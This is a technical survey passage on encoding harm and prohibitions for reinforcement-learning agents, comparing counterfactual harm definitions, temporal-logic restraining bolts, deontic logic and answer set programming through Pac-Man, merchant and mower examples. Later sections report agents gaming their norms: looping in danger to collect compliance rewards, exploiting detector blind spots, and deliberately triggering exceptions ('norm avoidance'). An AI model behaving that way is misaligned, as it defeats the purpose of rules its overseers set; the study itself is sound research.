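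Their main result concerns factual objectives, which depend only on the context, the action and the outcome. The discounted sum of rewards in an MDP is one example. They call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm. They prove that for any factual objective, some change in how outcomes come about would make maximising that objective lead to strictly harmful actions, even if the agent retrains. The proof assumes only that no action is so good or bad in itself that its outcome hardly matters. Maximising U − λh never leads to strictly harmful actions.

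The two treatments show why. If a designer penalises deaths after treatment 2 more heavily than deaths after treatment 1, the agent correctly chooses treatment 1. Now suppose the roles are reversed in a new population, so that treatment 1 kills some patients who would have recovered. Both survival rates are still 80%, so the data look the same, and the agent keeps choosing treatment 1 even after retraining.

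The theorem covers only single decisions, and it proves that a damaging change exists without showing that one is likely. Still, it shows that penalizing certain events prevents harm only as long as those events and harm coincide.

### Where the two definitions disagree

Beckers and colleagues object that, under the rival definition, an agent who takes the default action can never do harm. For example, a doctor who follows the guidelines may prescribe a drug that causes a terrible allergic reaction, yet the definition assigns zero harm if following the guidelines is the default. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline for comparison and need not be the approved action. To find out whether the drug harmed the patient, one compares giving it with giving no drug. This answers the objection, but it makes the choice of baseline very important.

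Their own counterexample involves a drowning soldier. His officer could swim out to him, but one enemy sharpshooter will kill the soldier if the officer tries, and another will kill him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. The officer could not have saved him. Yet AC2 permits holding fixed that the first sharpshooter doesn't fire while supposing that the officer swims out. In that imaginary case the soldier lives, so the officer counts as having harmed him. The same step gave the right answer about Anna and the deer, when Bert's not firing was held fixed, so it would be hard to ban it in one case and keep it in the other.

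To handle pre-emption, Richens and colleagues offer a version of their definition that counts only an action's effects along chosen causal paths. Anna's shot directly harmed the deer if we leave out the path from her shot to Bert's decision, but the total harm is zero if we include it. They argue that both answers are useful, and compare two stories to show why. In the first, a thief steals a dollar from Bob, which prevents another thief from stealing two. In the second, a woman shoots Bob dead before a captor can torture him to death. People tend to say that the thief harmed Bob and the woman did not, although the two stories have the same causal model. If those judgments are right, no formula can classify both cases correctly from the causal structure and utilities alone.

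A difference that matters more for writing norms is that a default utility is set for the victim, while a default action is set for the agent. In the tomato example, if the default utility is high enough for the forgetful neighbour to have harmed the plants, H1 also holds for the postman. So does H2, since he could have saved the plants by watering them. He therefore counts as having harmed them unless the modeller leaves him out of the model. With default actions, the neighbour's can be "water" and the postman's "walk past". This fits norms better, because an obligation to water also applies to a particular agent.

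Default actions are also easier to compute with. The definition by Beckers and colleagues requires searching through alternatives and sets of variables, which they admit is intractable in general, though they expect models of harm to be small in most cases. Richens and colleagues point out that this method cannot handle even their own model of drug doses, which has a continuous range of doses and outcomes.

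### A utility for a tree, a default for a ghost

Both definitions require the designer to supply a utility function for the being, a default and a causal model. Richens and colleagues also require a choice of paths in cases like the deer. In their definition, U is the utility function of the user, the person for whom the agent acts. To protect a bystander, the designer would have to calculate h with a separate utility function for the bystander.

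A utility function for a tree could be as simple as "alive or dead". *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses a utility with only two values, which experiments are supposed to track, and mentions sensitive environmental variables as something it might represent. However, an alive-or-dead utility would make any cutting that the tree survives harmless.

A finer scale raises the question of when to measure. Suppose the merchant cuts a hazel down to the stump and it grows back. Its condition is 0.2 in the first year and rises by 0.2 a year until it returns to 1 in the fifth. An uncut hazel stays at 1. If the outcome is the tree's condition in year ten, its utility is 1, so H1 fails and the merchant did no harm. If the outcome is the average condition over the ten years, its utility is 0.8, and with a default of 1 the merchant did harm.

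Richens and colleagues raise the same difficulty with an example about money. A thief takes some of Bob's money and a colleague replaces it, so Bob ends up at his default utility, and under H1 nobody harmed him. Averaging over time solves this for the hazel, because the lean years still count. But people can also dispute the default. If people have always cut the hazels in a wood every ten years, 0.8 might be the normal condition of a hazel there, just as a tip is normal for an American waiter, and then the merchant did no harm.

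The program tracks a Pac-Man ghost's position, its speed and whether it is scared. None of these is good or bad for the ghost, so the designer has to invent a utility function. An obvious choice is to rate being scared as worse than being normal. But eating a ghost ends its scared state, which lasts 40 frames, so a ghost eaten after ten frames is scared for up to 30 fewer frames. On that utility function, eating the ghost benefits it. The designer can avoid this by giving every eaten ghost a utility of 0, but then the definition of harm adds nothing to the rule against eating ghosts.

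A causal model is easier to provide for the Pac-Man ghost than for the hazel tree. The game is a program, so the designer can store the random numbers that moved the ghosts, change one of Pac-Man's moves and replay the rest. Modeling the hazel requires knowing how hazels respond to cutting, drought and disease, and whether other people would have cut the tree.

### One run or two

The Vienna group writes norms in LTLf, linear temporal logic over finite traces. A trace is the record of one finished run: a list that gives, for each step, the labels that were true at that step. The operator ♢ means "at some step". To forbid the merchant to extract wood, Neufeld and colleagues use the formula

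♢(at_tree ∧ extract),

which becomes true when he breaks the norm. Any program that has the trace can check it.

Comparative harm depends on what would have happened otherwise, so the trace alone does not determine it. Suppose the merchant fells a tree that would otherwise have stood for a century. Now suppose instead that he fells the same tree at the same step, but a bandit was about to fell it anyway. Unless some label records the bandit's intentions, the two traces are identical, so every LTLf formula has the same truth value on both. Yet on the comparative account, the merchant left the tree worse off only in the first case. No formula over these labels can therefore express "left the tree worse off", although one can express "extracted wood from a tree".

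This isn't always a disadvantage. A formula that records Anna's shot hitting the deer is true whatever Bert planned to do, so it avoids the problem of pre-emption. Similarly, if the norm obliges the neighbour to water the tomatoes by Sunday, the postman doesn't violate it by failing to water them. The formula does worse when the same event can be good or bad for its victim. The merchant may save a tree by cutting out infected wood, but would still violate the norm.

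LTLf can make one kind of comparison, between different moments of the same run. If "healthy" is a label for the tree's health and ◦ means "at the next step", the formula ♢(healthy ∧ extract ∧ ◦¬healthy) is true if the tree was healthy when the merchant extracted wood and unhealthy immediately afterwards. This uses a historical baseline, because it compares the tree's health with what it was before. But the formula would also be true if a drought at that moment, rather than the merchant, made the tree unhealthy. It would not cover the harm to a sapling that he kept in the dark, which failed to grow but never got worse.

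To compare a run with one that did not happen, the logic needs an operator for "what would have happened if". Kazemi and Paoletti (2022), in *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes*, add one. They point out that ordinary temporal logics evaluate a formula for one fixed configuration of a system, such as a single policy. In their logic, PCFTL, one can write

I@5.P≥0.9(φ),

which is true if φ would have had a probability of at least 90% had the change I happened five steps ago. Let I replace the merchant's policy with one that leaves trees alone, and let φ state that the tree is standing at the end. If this formula is true and the actual tree is not standing, the merchant has probably left it worse off.

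Evaluating such a formula requires a structural causal model of the MDP as well as the trace. The model writes each random transition as an equation, S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t, U_t), where S is the state, A is the action and U is an unobserved variable that accounts for all the randomness. *Abduction* finds the values of U that fit the observed run, *action* changes the policy, and *prediction* reruns the equations with those values of U. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) uses the same method for counterfactual inference. *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2023) instead builds on David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, which relies on similarity between possible worlds. Its logic can also be applied to a learning agent's trajectories, but somebody has to define which runs count as similar.

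An MDP on its own does not contain enough information for abduction. Suppose that 80 out of 100 trees survive the year if the merchant leaves them alone, and 50 if he cuts them. He cuts a tree and it dies. Perhaps every tree that survives cutting would also have survived without it. Then 50 trees live either way, 30 live only if left alone and 20 die either way, so the dead tree had a 60% chance of surviving if left alone (30 of the 50 that die after cutting). Or perhaps cutting clears an infection and saves the 20 trees that would otherwise have died. Then all 50 trees that die after cutting would have lived if left alone, and the chance was 100%. Both cases have the same transition probabilities, so no amount of data on survival rates can distinguish them.

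Kazemi and Paoletti acknowledge that counterfactual questions in MDPs have no unique answer. They adopt a construction by Oberst and Sontag that assumes "counterfactual stability", meaning that an observed outcome stays the same under a change unless the change makes some other outcome relatively more likely. For the felled tree, this gives 60%. The assumption is sensible if cutting only weakens trees but wrong if it sometimes cures them, so the designer needs to know how cutting affects trees before relying on it.

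The comparison can be made outside the formula. A labelling function could use a causal model to label a step "worse off", and ♢(worse_off) would then be an ordinary LTLf formula. The learning process could also make the comparison. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the action that is better on average and counts an individual as harmed at a step if that action gives it a worse outcome than the alternative would have. The harm rate is the share of individuals harmed in this way. In the example of the trees, leaving them alone is better on average, and its harm rate is between 0 and 20%, depending on how many trees cutting would have saved. Impact measures, which penalise an agent for changing its surroundings, often depend on a similar baseline.

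Each of these methods needs a causal model. Neufeld and colleagues use model-free learning, in which the agent has no model of its environment. Such an agent can learn to avoid an event that someone has labelled, but it cannot work out for itself what would otherwise have happened to the tree.

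## Writing the prohibition in logic

The Vienna group attaches its norms to events, such as Pac-Man eating a ghost, which can be recognized without knowing what would otherwise have happened to the ghost. "Do not eat ghosts" is about as simple as a norm can be, but logicians have written it in three quite different formal languages, and sometimes Pac-Man breaks the norm in one version but not in another.

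### From benevolence to a forbidden move

Defeasible deontic logic is designed for rules with exceptions. It has three kinds of arrow. A strict rule, a → b, always holds. A defeasible rule, a ⇒ b, holds unless a fact or another rule defeats it. A defeater, a ⤳ b, stops a defeasible rule from establishing ¬b but cannot establish b. The letter C after an arrow marks a constitutive rule, whose conclusion is a fact, and O marks a regulative rule, whose conclusion is an obligation.

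Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, used this logic for a "benevolent" Pac-Man in a small maze with a single blue ghost. The norms start a long way from the maze:

- O(benevolent | ⊤): Pac-Man must be benevolent. The symbol ⊤ is a condition that is always true.
- C(eat(person), ¬benevolent): eating a person counts as not being benevolent.
- C(eat(blueGhost), eat(person)): eating the blue ghost counts as eating a person.

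Further rules have to connect benevolence to Pac-Man's five possible moves. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had already worked out such rules for the plain ban on eating ghosts. Going north counts as eating a ghost if the ghost is scared and "in north range", meaning within one step of the cell north of Pac-Man. When it does, a ban on eating ghosts also bans going north, so they rewrite each "counts as" rule that lies below a prohibition as a regulative rule, which applies the prohibition to the more concrete act.

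Suppose Pac-Man is at (2,3) and the scared blue ghost is at (2,4), directly to the north. Together, the two sets of rules give this derivation:

| Step | Rule | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⇒_O benevolent | Pac-Man must be benevolent |
| 2 | O(benevolent) ⇒_O ¬eat(person) | It must not eat a person |
| 3 | O(¬eat(person)) ⇒_O ¬eat(blueGhost) | It must not eat the blue ghost |
| 4 | pacman(2,3), blueGhost(2,4) →_C inNorthRange(blueGhost) | The ghost is in north range |
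| 5 | scared(blueGhost), inNorthRange(blueGhost), O(¬eat(blueGhost)) ⇒_O ¬North | It must not go north |

The theorem prover, SPINdle, reports the last conclusion as +∂_O ¬North. The plus sign means "proved", ∂ means that the proof is defeasible, and O means that the conclusion is an obligation. The proof requires a rule that supports the conclusion and has all its conditions met. Every rule for the opposite conclusion must also either fail to apply or lose to a stronger rule. Here no rule requires or permits Pac-Man to go north or to eat the ghost, so the proof succeeds.

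The 2021 supervisor blocks prohibited moves. In the 2022 version, Pac-Man may make any move, but during training it loses points for any move that the prover can show is prohibited.

The range rule is deliberately cautious, because Pac-Man does not know where the ghost will go next. It prohibits going north even if the ghost then moves away. The rule also misses the case where a ghost arrives just as Pac-Man eats a power pellet, so that Pac-Man eats both in the same step. The ghost was not yet scared when the prover checked the move, so no rule prohibited it. Neufeld and colleagues compare this to doing something unethical without being able to recognise that it is unethical.

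A benevolent Pac-Man behaves exactly like one with a direct ban on eating the blue ghost. Deriving the ban from benevolence is useful when the norm has to cover new cases. For a larger maze with a second ghost, Neufeld added just one rule, C(eat(orangeGhost), eat(person)), under which eating the orange ghost counts as eating a person. The designer of a mower could likewise write that running over a hedgehog counts as harming an animal, and add frogs later. But the prover guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the rules. Neufeld decided that a ghost is a person, and the prover would have worked just as well with the opposite decision.

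### "Always" does not mean "ought"

Running a theorem prover at every step is slow, and the supervisor evaluates only the next move. Formulas in linear temporal logic describe whole runs, and engineers already have methods for training agents to satisfy them. The obvious translation of the ban is □¬eat, where □ means "at every step" and "eat" is shorthand for eat_blue ∨ eat_orange.

This formula describes a Pac-Man that never eats a ghost, which is different from one that ought not to. Guido Governatori, a logician who also worked on the supervisor, argued in *Thou Shalt Is Not You Will* (2015) that such translations are a mistake, and Neufeld and colleagues take up his argument. A weak permission is only the absence of a prohibition, so if □ meant "ought", "Pac-Man may stop" would become ¬□¬stop. This is equivalent to ♢stop, which means that Pac-Man stops at some point, so the permission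 would be false if he never used it.

They also prove that a better translation would not help. Suppose temporal logic had a formula for every norm that was true on exactly the runs that comply with it. On a run that complies with some obligation, the obligation's formula is true. The negation of the obligation is a permission, and no run can violate a permission, so the negated formula must also be true on that run, which is a contradiction. The proof assumes that permissions and obligations must meet the same standard, and dropping that assumption could avoid the contradiction.

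Neufeld and colleagues use a more modest *compliance specification*, which picks out the runs that comply with an obligation without expressing the obligation itself. For O(p | q), it is □(q → p). They also automate the translation from deontic logic. Their algorithm gives the prover every combination of labels, records which ones involve a violation, and produces a formula that excludes them. The number of combinations doubles with each extra label, but the algorithm only has to run once, before training.

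□¬eat is a correct compliance specification for the ban on eating ghosts, but it stops being useful when Pac-Man is trapped in a corridor with a scared ghost closing in from each side. If Pac-Man cannot avoid eating one of them, the formula is false whether he eats one or both, so an agent that only tries to make the formula true has no reason to stop at one. A program that blocked every violating move would leave Pac-Man with no move. Similarly, on a map where the merchant can't leave home without entering a dangerous area, □¬at_danger requires him to stay at home.

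In such cases, the 2021 supervisor looks for the lesser evil. It scores each move by adding the assumption that the move is obligatory, running the prover again, and subtracting the number of rules defeated by that assumption from the number that apply. Pac-Man then chooses among the moves with the highest score. If the moves towards the two ghosts score equally, the learned policy determines which ghost to eat. The supervisor also logs every violation. For a later version of the game, Neufeld and colleagues used the log to identify four places in the maze where Pac-Man might be unable to comply, and added a norm against entering them when a ghost is near.

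### Describing the violation instead

Another approach goes back to the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 reduced obligation to necessity and a sanction:

Op = N(¬p → S).

N means "necessarily" and S means that there is a sanction. On this definition, p is obligatory if failing to do p necessarily leads to a sanction. Taken literally, this is implausible, because cruelty to animals is prohibited even though it often goes unpunished. The definition works better if S means only that somebody has violated a norm, whether or not a punishment follows.

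In their *normative restraining bolts*, Neufeld and colleagues turn Anderson's idea into a training method. (In *Star Wars*, a restraining bolt is a device that keeps a droid obedient.) A normative restraining bolt consists of a labelling function and a list of pairs (ψ, −r). Each ψ is a violation specification, an LTLf formula that becomes true when the agent breaks a norm, and r is the number of points that the agent then loses. In the newest version, for deep reinforcement learning, Neufeld and colleagues write the ban on eating ghosts as

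(♢(eat_blue ∨ eat_orange), −r).

The formula is true if Pac-Man eats the blue or orange ghost at some step. It doesn't rule out any run. A trapped Pac-Man loses r points for the ghost it cannot avoid eating, but it can still limit its loss by sparing the other.

Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues, who invented the original restraining bolt in 2019, instead gave the agent a reward for making a formula true. Neufeld and colleagues show why this works badly for norms. The compliance specification for a ban on logging is □(at_tree → ¬extract), which stays true until the merchant cuts wood at a tree, even if there are no trees nearby. He therefore receives the reward r at nearly every step, and he collects more of it by taking a longer journey.

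On the small map where sparing the tree is worth about 75 points and felling it about 143, the merchant has three policies to consider:

- He obeys the ban and sells only ore: 75 + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹).
- He takes the wood as well: 143 + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴.
- He stays with the bandits and makes 15 hopeless attempts to escape, after which he loses 50 points for the damage: r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵.

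With γ = 0.9, obeying is better than taking the wood only if the reward r is greater than about 103, and better than staying with the bandits only if r is less than about 60. No value of r satisfies both conditions, so any reward large enough to make the agent spare the tree also makes it worthwhile for it to stand in a dangerous cell and be attacked. In the experiments, agents rewarded for compliance did get stuck in cycles to prolong the run. A different γ might solve the problem, but the designer may already have tuned γ for the agent's main task.

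If the merchant instead loses r for a violation and gains nothing for compliance, the long sums disappear. Staying with the bandits is then worth about −10 points, compared with 75 for obeying the ban.

### Conditions and deadlines

The violation specification is the negation of the compliance specification. Since ¬□(β → α) is equivalent to ♢(β ∧ ¬α), an agent violates O(α | β) if at some step β is true and α is not. The ban on eating ghosts fits this pattern, with ⊤ for β and ¬(eat_blue ∨ eat_orange) for α. Neufeld and colleagues call such obligations punctual, and add patterns for two kinds of norm that extend over time. These patterns use the operator U ("until"), where φ U χ is true if χ becomes true at some step and φ is true at every step before that.

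A maintenance obligation starts when β is true and requires the agent to keep α true until a deadline δ. Its violation specification is

♢(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)).

For example, a mower that detects a hedgehog might have to keep its blades off until the animal has left. It violates this norm if its blades are on at any step after the detection and before the hedgehog has left.

An achievement obligation requires the agent to make α true at least once before the deadline. Its violation specification is

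♢(β ∧ (¬α U δ)).

The merchant's duty to reach the market before sundown is written as the violation ♢(at_home ∧ (¬at_market U sundown)), which means that at some point he was at home and from then on was not at the market until sundown. Neufeld and colleagues use the same pattern in Pac-Man for a "hungry" norm, which requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100. This norm conflicts with the ban, and some of their experiments apply both at once.

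### An automaton that resets

A formula with a deadline depends on earlier events, but the reward in an MDP depends only on what is happening now. Neufeld and colleagues therefore convert each formula into a finite automaton, which reads the labels one step at a time and changes its state accordingly. The automaton for the merchant's deadline, for example, tracks whether he has left home without yet reaching the market. Adding the automaton's state to the state that the agent observes makes the process Markov again. However, the number of combined states can grow exponentially with the number of norms.

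The automaton for the ban on eating ghosts has a starting state and a final state. It stays in the starting state until Pac-Man eats a ghost. It then moves to the final state, and Pac-Man loses r points.

Without further changes, the automaton would stay in the final state, because "at some step Pac-Man ate a ghost" remains true for the rest of the game. If Pac-Man ate a ghost at step 100 of a 250-step game, it would lose r points 151 times. It would then have no reason to spare the next ghost, since it would be losing the points anyway. For punctual and achievement obligations, the automaton therefore returns to its starting state after each violation. For maintenance obligations, it returns to the state it was in just before the violation. The obligation is still in force, so a mower that runs its blades for three steps next to a hedgehog violates its norm three times.

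The reset changes the merchant's behavior. Neufeld and colleagues forced him to cross one dangerous area, then let him choose whether to enter a second. He avoided it, but they note that without the reset he would have gone in, because he would have been losing points either way.

The restraining bolt and the theorem prover can give different results for the same behaviour. If Pac-Man moves towards a scared ghost that then gets away, the prover finds a violation but the LTLf formula stays false. If Pac-Man eats a ghost in the same step as a power pellet, the formula becomes true even though the prover found no violation. Designers who care about recklessness as well as injury would need a second formula for dangerous moves.

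### Making the missing prohibition costly

The third language is answer set programming (ASP), in which the programmer describes what a solution must look like and a solver finds the sets of statements, called answer sets, that fit the description. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, use three kinds of statement:

- head :- body. If the body is true, so is the head.
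- :- body. No answer set may make the body true.
- :~ body. [w:l] An answer set may make the body true, but at a cost of w on level l.

The last kind is a weak constraint. The solver minimises the total penalty on the highest level first, then on the next, so no reduction on a lower level can make up for an increase on a higher one.

All their encodings share a core. For every action X, the solver guesses whether X is obligatory, whether X is forbidden and whether the agent does X. The hard constraint `:- F(X), Do(X).` excludes every answer set in which the agent does something forbidden. The core also attaches a small penalty to each obligation and prohibition, so the solver doesn't introduce any unnecessarily.

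The norm about the blue ghost can then take this form:

:~ −F(eat(blue_ghost)). [1:3]

The minus sign means "not", so an answer set receives a penalty of 1 on level 3 if eating the blue ghost is not forbidden in it. This bans eating the ghost indirectly. The core does not allow an agent to do anything forbidden, so any answer set in which Pac-Man eats the ghost lacks the prohibition. The solver accepts such an answer set only if no alternative has a lower penalty. Pac-Man therefore never breaks a prohibition in this encoding. When it can't comply, the answer set omits the prohibition and receives the penalty instead.

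The solver also needs a definition of the moves that might lead to eating a ghost. Pac-Man and the ghosts move at most one cell per step, so just before Pac-Man eats a ghost, the ghost is next to Pac-Man, two cells away in a straight line, or diagonally adjacent. Hatschka and colleagues forbid moves that could bring Pac-Man into contact with a scared ghost in any of these positions. They also forbid stopping if a scared ghost could then run into Pac-Man.

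When Pac-Man is in a corner, all five moves might be dangerous. A further hard constraint prevents the program from forbidding all of them, so the solver leaves at least one move open, choosing the option with the lowest penalty. If the norm about the blue ghost is on a higher level than the one about the orange ghost, Pac-Man moves toward the orange one. With the prover in the 2021 supervisor, by contrast, the learned policy would choose unless somebody had ranked the norms.

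Hatschka and colleagues replaced the original prover in the 2021 supervisor with their program, which took about a third less time on average. But they found that even a simple obligation can need many constraints, because the programmer has to work out every way of breaking it. They also expect difficulties with norms like "See to it that the child stays dry". To comply, an agent must avoid wetting the child and may also have to keep the child indoors when rain is coming. A norm to keep a hedgehog safe would be just as hard to encode for the same reason.

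### The vegetarian exception

In the earlier papers, the vegetarian Pac-Man may eat only the orange ghost, which Hatschka and colleagues liken to cheese, but in the 2026 paper it may eat only the blue one. Both ghosts move at random, so the choice has little effect on the game, but it matters when comparing results for individual ghosts.

There are two ways to write the norm. The earlier papers narrow the ban to the blue ghost, which leaves eating the orange ghost weakly permitted because no norm covers it. The 2026 paper keeps the ban on both ghosts and adds a strong permission, P(eat_blue | ⊤). This takes more work, but it keeps the general rule visible and makes the exception easy to remove.

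Neufeld also tested a permission to eat the blue ghost, written in defeasible deontic logic as the defeater ⤳_O eat(blueGhost). It blocks step 3 of the derivation above. Step 5 then lacks one of its conditions, so the prover can no longer derive that Pac-Man must not go north. The duty of benevolence and the ban on eating people are unaffected. With the permission added to the other norms during training, Pac-Man ate ghosts exactly as it had without any norms.

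In a restraining bolt, an exception is a refund. The designer keeps the pair (♢(eat_blue ∨ eat_orange), −r) and adds (♢eat_blue, +r), so eating the blue ghost costs r points and immediately earns them back. In ASP, the designer adds a condition to the weak constraint, so that the missing prohibition costs nothing when the exception applies:

:~ not Exception, −F(eat(orange_ghost)). [1:2]

Hatschka and colleagues use this last rule in a "weak vegan" version of the game, where Pac-Man must never eat the blue ghost and must not eat the orange one unless Pac-Man has already eaten a ghost. This is a strange way to protect anyone, because once Pac-Man breaks the rule by eating the orange ghost, that ghost has no protection for the rest of the game.

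When one norm overrides another in defeasible deontic logic, the weaker norm no longer counts, so an agent that follows the stronger one has complied fully. Neufeld considers this right for a driver who breaks the speed limit to get a dying child to hospital, but thinks it may be wrong when the agent's own actions caused the conflict. For example, a mower might have driven so fast that it could only choose between hitting a hedgehog and hitting a frog. A smaller penalty for violating the overridden norm would encourage the agent to avoid such situations, but her 2022 method cannot assign one.

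### Giving up a turn after eating a ghost

An exception removes a prohibition, whereas a contrary-to-duty obligation leaves it in force and adds a duty for agents who have violated it. Deontic logicians illustrate the difference with three rules for a cottage: there must be no fence; if there is a fence, it must be white; and if the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence. By the sea, a fence of any colour is allowed. Inland, painting the fence white makes things better, but the owner is still violating the first rule.

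For Pac-Man, the contrary-to-duty obligation is to stop for one turn after eating a ghost. In temporal logic, adding it to the compliance specification has no effect. The formula

□¬eat ∧ □(eat → stop)

is equivalent to □¬eat, since in a run without eating, the second part is automatically true. Neufeld and colleagues prove that this holds more generally. They also consider a weaker standard, which counts a run as compliant if the agent makes up for every violation by meeting the duty that follows from it. But then the original prohibition has no effect. They cite a well-known example: you ought not to kill, but if you kill, you ought to kill gently. Under the weaker standard, gentle murder complies fully. The merchant under this standard may walk into every dangerous area as long as he hands over his goods, and his best route leads through both of them.

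Restraining bolts avoid this because each norm has its own formula and its own penalty. Neufeld and colleagues write the duty as O(stop | eat_blue ∨ eat_orange), and the general pattern turns it into

♢((eat_blue ∨ eat_orange) ∧ ¬stop).

Pac-Man loses points once if it eats a ghost and then stops, and twice if it eats a ghost and carries on. The formula works if "eat_blue" describes the state Pac-Man has just reached by eating the ghost and "stop" describes what it does next. If both labels described the same move, Pac-Man could never comply, and the formula would need the operator ◦, "at the next step".

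The ASP version adds a penalty if Pac-Man eats a ghost and stopping is not obligatory. Hatschka and colleagues noticed that stopping next to the other ghost could lead to a second violation, so they ranked sparing the blue ghost above the duty to stop.

Defeasible deontic logic can express such duties, but Neufeld's 2022 method does not work well when the original duty and the fallback duty apply to the same move. Suppose an agent can do a, b or c. It must do a, and if it does not, it must do b. Because it can do only one thing at a time, the duty to do a implies that b and c are both forbidden. Strict rules produce these prohibitions and defeat the fallback duty to do b. The agent then loses as many points for b as for c, so it has no reason to prefer b. The duty to stop mostly avoids this problem because it applies one move after the violation.

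### One violation or two

If the two ghosts are in the same place and Pac-Man eats both in one step, this counts as one violation under the single formula ♢(eat_blue ∨ eat_orange), because "or" is true whether one part is true or both are. If Pac-Man eats them in different steps, the automaton resets in between, and there are two violations. With two formulas, ♢eat_blue and ♢eat_orange, each with its own penalty, there are two violations in either case.

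Both versions forbid the same acts, but they penalize eating two ghosts in one step differently. With the single formula, the second ghost adds no penalty and earns Pac-Man another 200 points. The problem is worse for the vegetarian Pac-Man, which gets the penalty r refunded for eating the blue ghost. If it eats both ghosts at once, the refund cancels the whole penalty, even though it has also eaten the protected orange ghost. With two separate formulas, each ghost carries its own penalty, and the refund cancels only the one for the blue ghost.

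The theorem-prover method has a similar gap. Neufeld deducts a fixed number of points for any prohibited move, however many ghosts are in its path.

Two ghosts rarely share a cell, but a tractor can easily hit five sheep in one step, which is a single violation under ♢hit_sheep. LTLf labels can only be true or false, so the designer needs a separate label and formula for each animal to count the sheep. This is feasible for a flock with ear tags but not for frogs in a meadow.

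### Do not extract wood at a tree

The merchant's ban on logging also starts from an abstract duty. In defeasible deontic logic, Neufeld and colleagues write it as follows:

- ⇒_O env: the merchant must be environmentally friendly.
- deforest →_C ¬env: deforestation counts as not being environmentally friendly.
- at_wood, pickup →_C deforest: picking up wood counts as deforestation.

They added a strong permission to pick up wood if the merchant has none. With these rules, the merchant picked up wood only once but kept felling trees and leaving the timber on the ground, because extraction alone earned him a small reward. They then added the rule at_tree, extract →_C deforest, with a matching permission, and he felled only one tree. The abstract norm had been right, but the original "counts as" rule had applied it to the wrong action.

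In temporal logic, they first had to describe actions through the states before and after them, since their labels applied only to states. Felling a tree became "at a tree now, at wood in the next step". This is too broad, because it also describes a merchant who walks from a tree to a neighbouring cell where wood is already lying. The later restraining bolts include the action itself in the trace, so the violation is simply ♢(at_tree ∧ extract), with a refund for ♢(at_tree ∧ extract ∧ ¬has_wood). Following the recipe by Hatschka and colleagues, the same norm in ASP would be

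:~ −F(extract), at_tree, not Exception. [1:2]

where "Exception" is true if the merchant has no wood.

The LTLf formula counts the steps in which the merchant extracts wood. In the game this equals the number of trees felled, because felling a tree takes one step. A real logging robot might need ten steps to saw through a trunk, and would then commit ten violations for one tree. A machine that cleared three trees in a single step would commit only one violation. A label such as "tree_falls", which is true only at the moment a tree comes down, would solve the first problem. Solving the second would require a separate label for each tree.

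## Harm that the formula does not catch

A separate label for every tree would make the count of felled trees correct, but labels cover only the harms that somebody thought of. A mower whose violation specification is ♢hit_hedgehog learns to steer around the hedgehogs in front of it, but it may still drive over a nest of young ones in the long grass. With no label for nests, the formula stays false and the mower receives no penalty. The designer can add that label, but the mower could still cause other unlabelled harm, such as leaking oil into the pond where the hedgehogs drink.

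### Wrong labels

A detector that supplies the labels will sometimes report violations that never happened and miss others that did. Neufeld and colleagues name this as an open difficulty for their 2026 deep-learning agents. An agent trained on such noisy labels receives some penalties it shouldn't and avoids others it should receive, which can slow training and produce a worse policy.

Random detection errors are easier to deal with than systematic ones. Suppose a mower should lose r points for each hedgehog it hits, but the detector misses one hit in five. If the misses are random, the expected penalty is 0.8r per hedgehog, and the designer can restore the intended penalty by raising r by a quarter. If the detector misses every hedgehog in the shade, the mower loses r points for a hit in the sun and none for a hit in the shade. No value of r protects the hedgehogs in the shade, and the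 mower learns in training that it can drive over them without penalty.

Even with correct labels, an agent may confuse protected beings with unprotected ones. Neufeld and colleagues trained some Pac-Man agents on images of the screen instead of a list of game facts. Under the vegetarian norm, these agents ate the protected orange ghost about 0.10 times per game, roughly twice as often as agents that learned from the facts with the same algorithm. Scared ghosts turn very pale orange and blue, which are hard to tell apart. Agents trained with a different algorithm made the opposite error, eating the permitted blue ghost only 0.73 times per game, compared with 1.8 without any norms, probably because they also had trouble distinguishing the two.

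### Harm that comes later

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase is intact when the agent lets go of it and breaks a few steps later, at the end of the belt. A formula that covers only damage at the next step, like the one for the healthy tree, stays false. The designer could write ♢vase_broken instead, but this would also penalise the agent for vases that other people break.

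Even that formula misses damage done after the run ends, because LTLf describes only the finished trace. A tractor that blocks a ditch in April has finished its job long before the pond dries out in June and the tadpoles die.

Late penalties are also hard to learn from. Under Pac-Man's "hungry" norm, for example, the penalty for not eating a ghost in time comes well after the moves that led to it. Neufeld and colleagues' image-trained agents learned this norm when trained on it alone, but training failed when it conflicted with the ban on eating ghosts. So even if a formula correctly detected the tadpoles' deaths, the tractor might not learn to leave the ditch open.

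### Bringing about the exception

In one version of the vegan game, Pac-Man may eat an adjacent orange ghost as a last resort to protect itself. Eating ghosts still earns points, so Pac-Man has a reason to approach orange ones and eat them. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) calls this norm avoidance, meaning that the agent obeys the letter of a norm but gets around its purpose, for example by deliberately triggering an exception. He compares it to people who adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns partly so they could go outside.

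The merchant's permission to fell a tree when he has no wood allows the same trick. If he drops his wood, the permission covers the next tree. The game's penalty for unloading goods away from the market discourages this, but that penalty is separate from the norm.

To define norm avoidance, Alcaraz separates two notions that logicians usually treat as one. An agent *fails to comply* with a prohibition whenever it does the forbidden thing, even if an exception has suspended the prohibition. It *violates* the prohibition only if no exception applies. A step from one state to the next is norm avoidant if an exception has suspended the norm, the agent fails to comply with it, and the agent lacks a suitable excuse. He recognises two excuses:

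- Something other than the agent suspended the norm, and no path to the agent's goal complies with it.
- The norm was suspended while the agent was on a fully compliant path to one of its goals, and no other compliant path would have left the norm in force.

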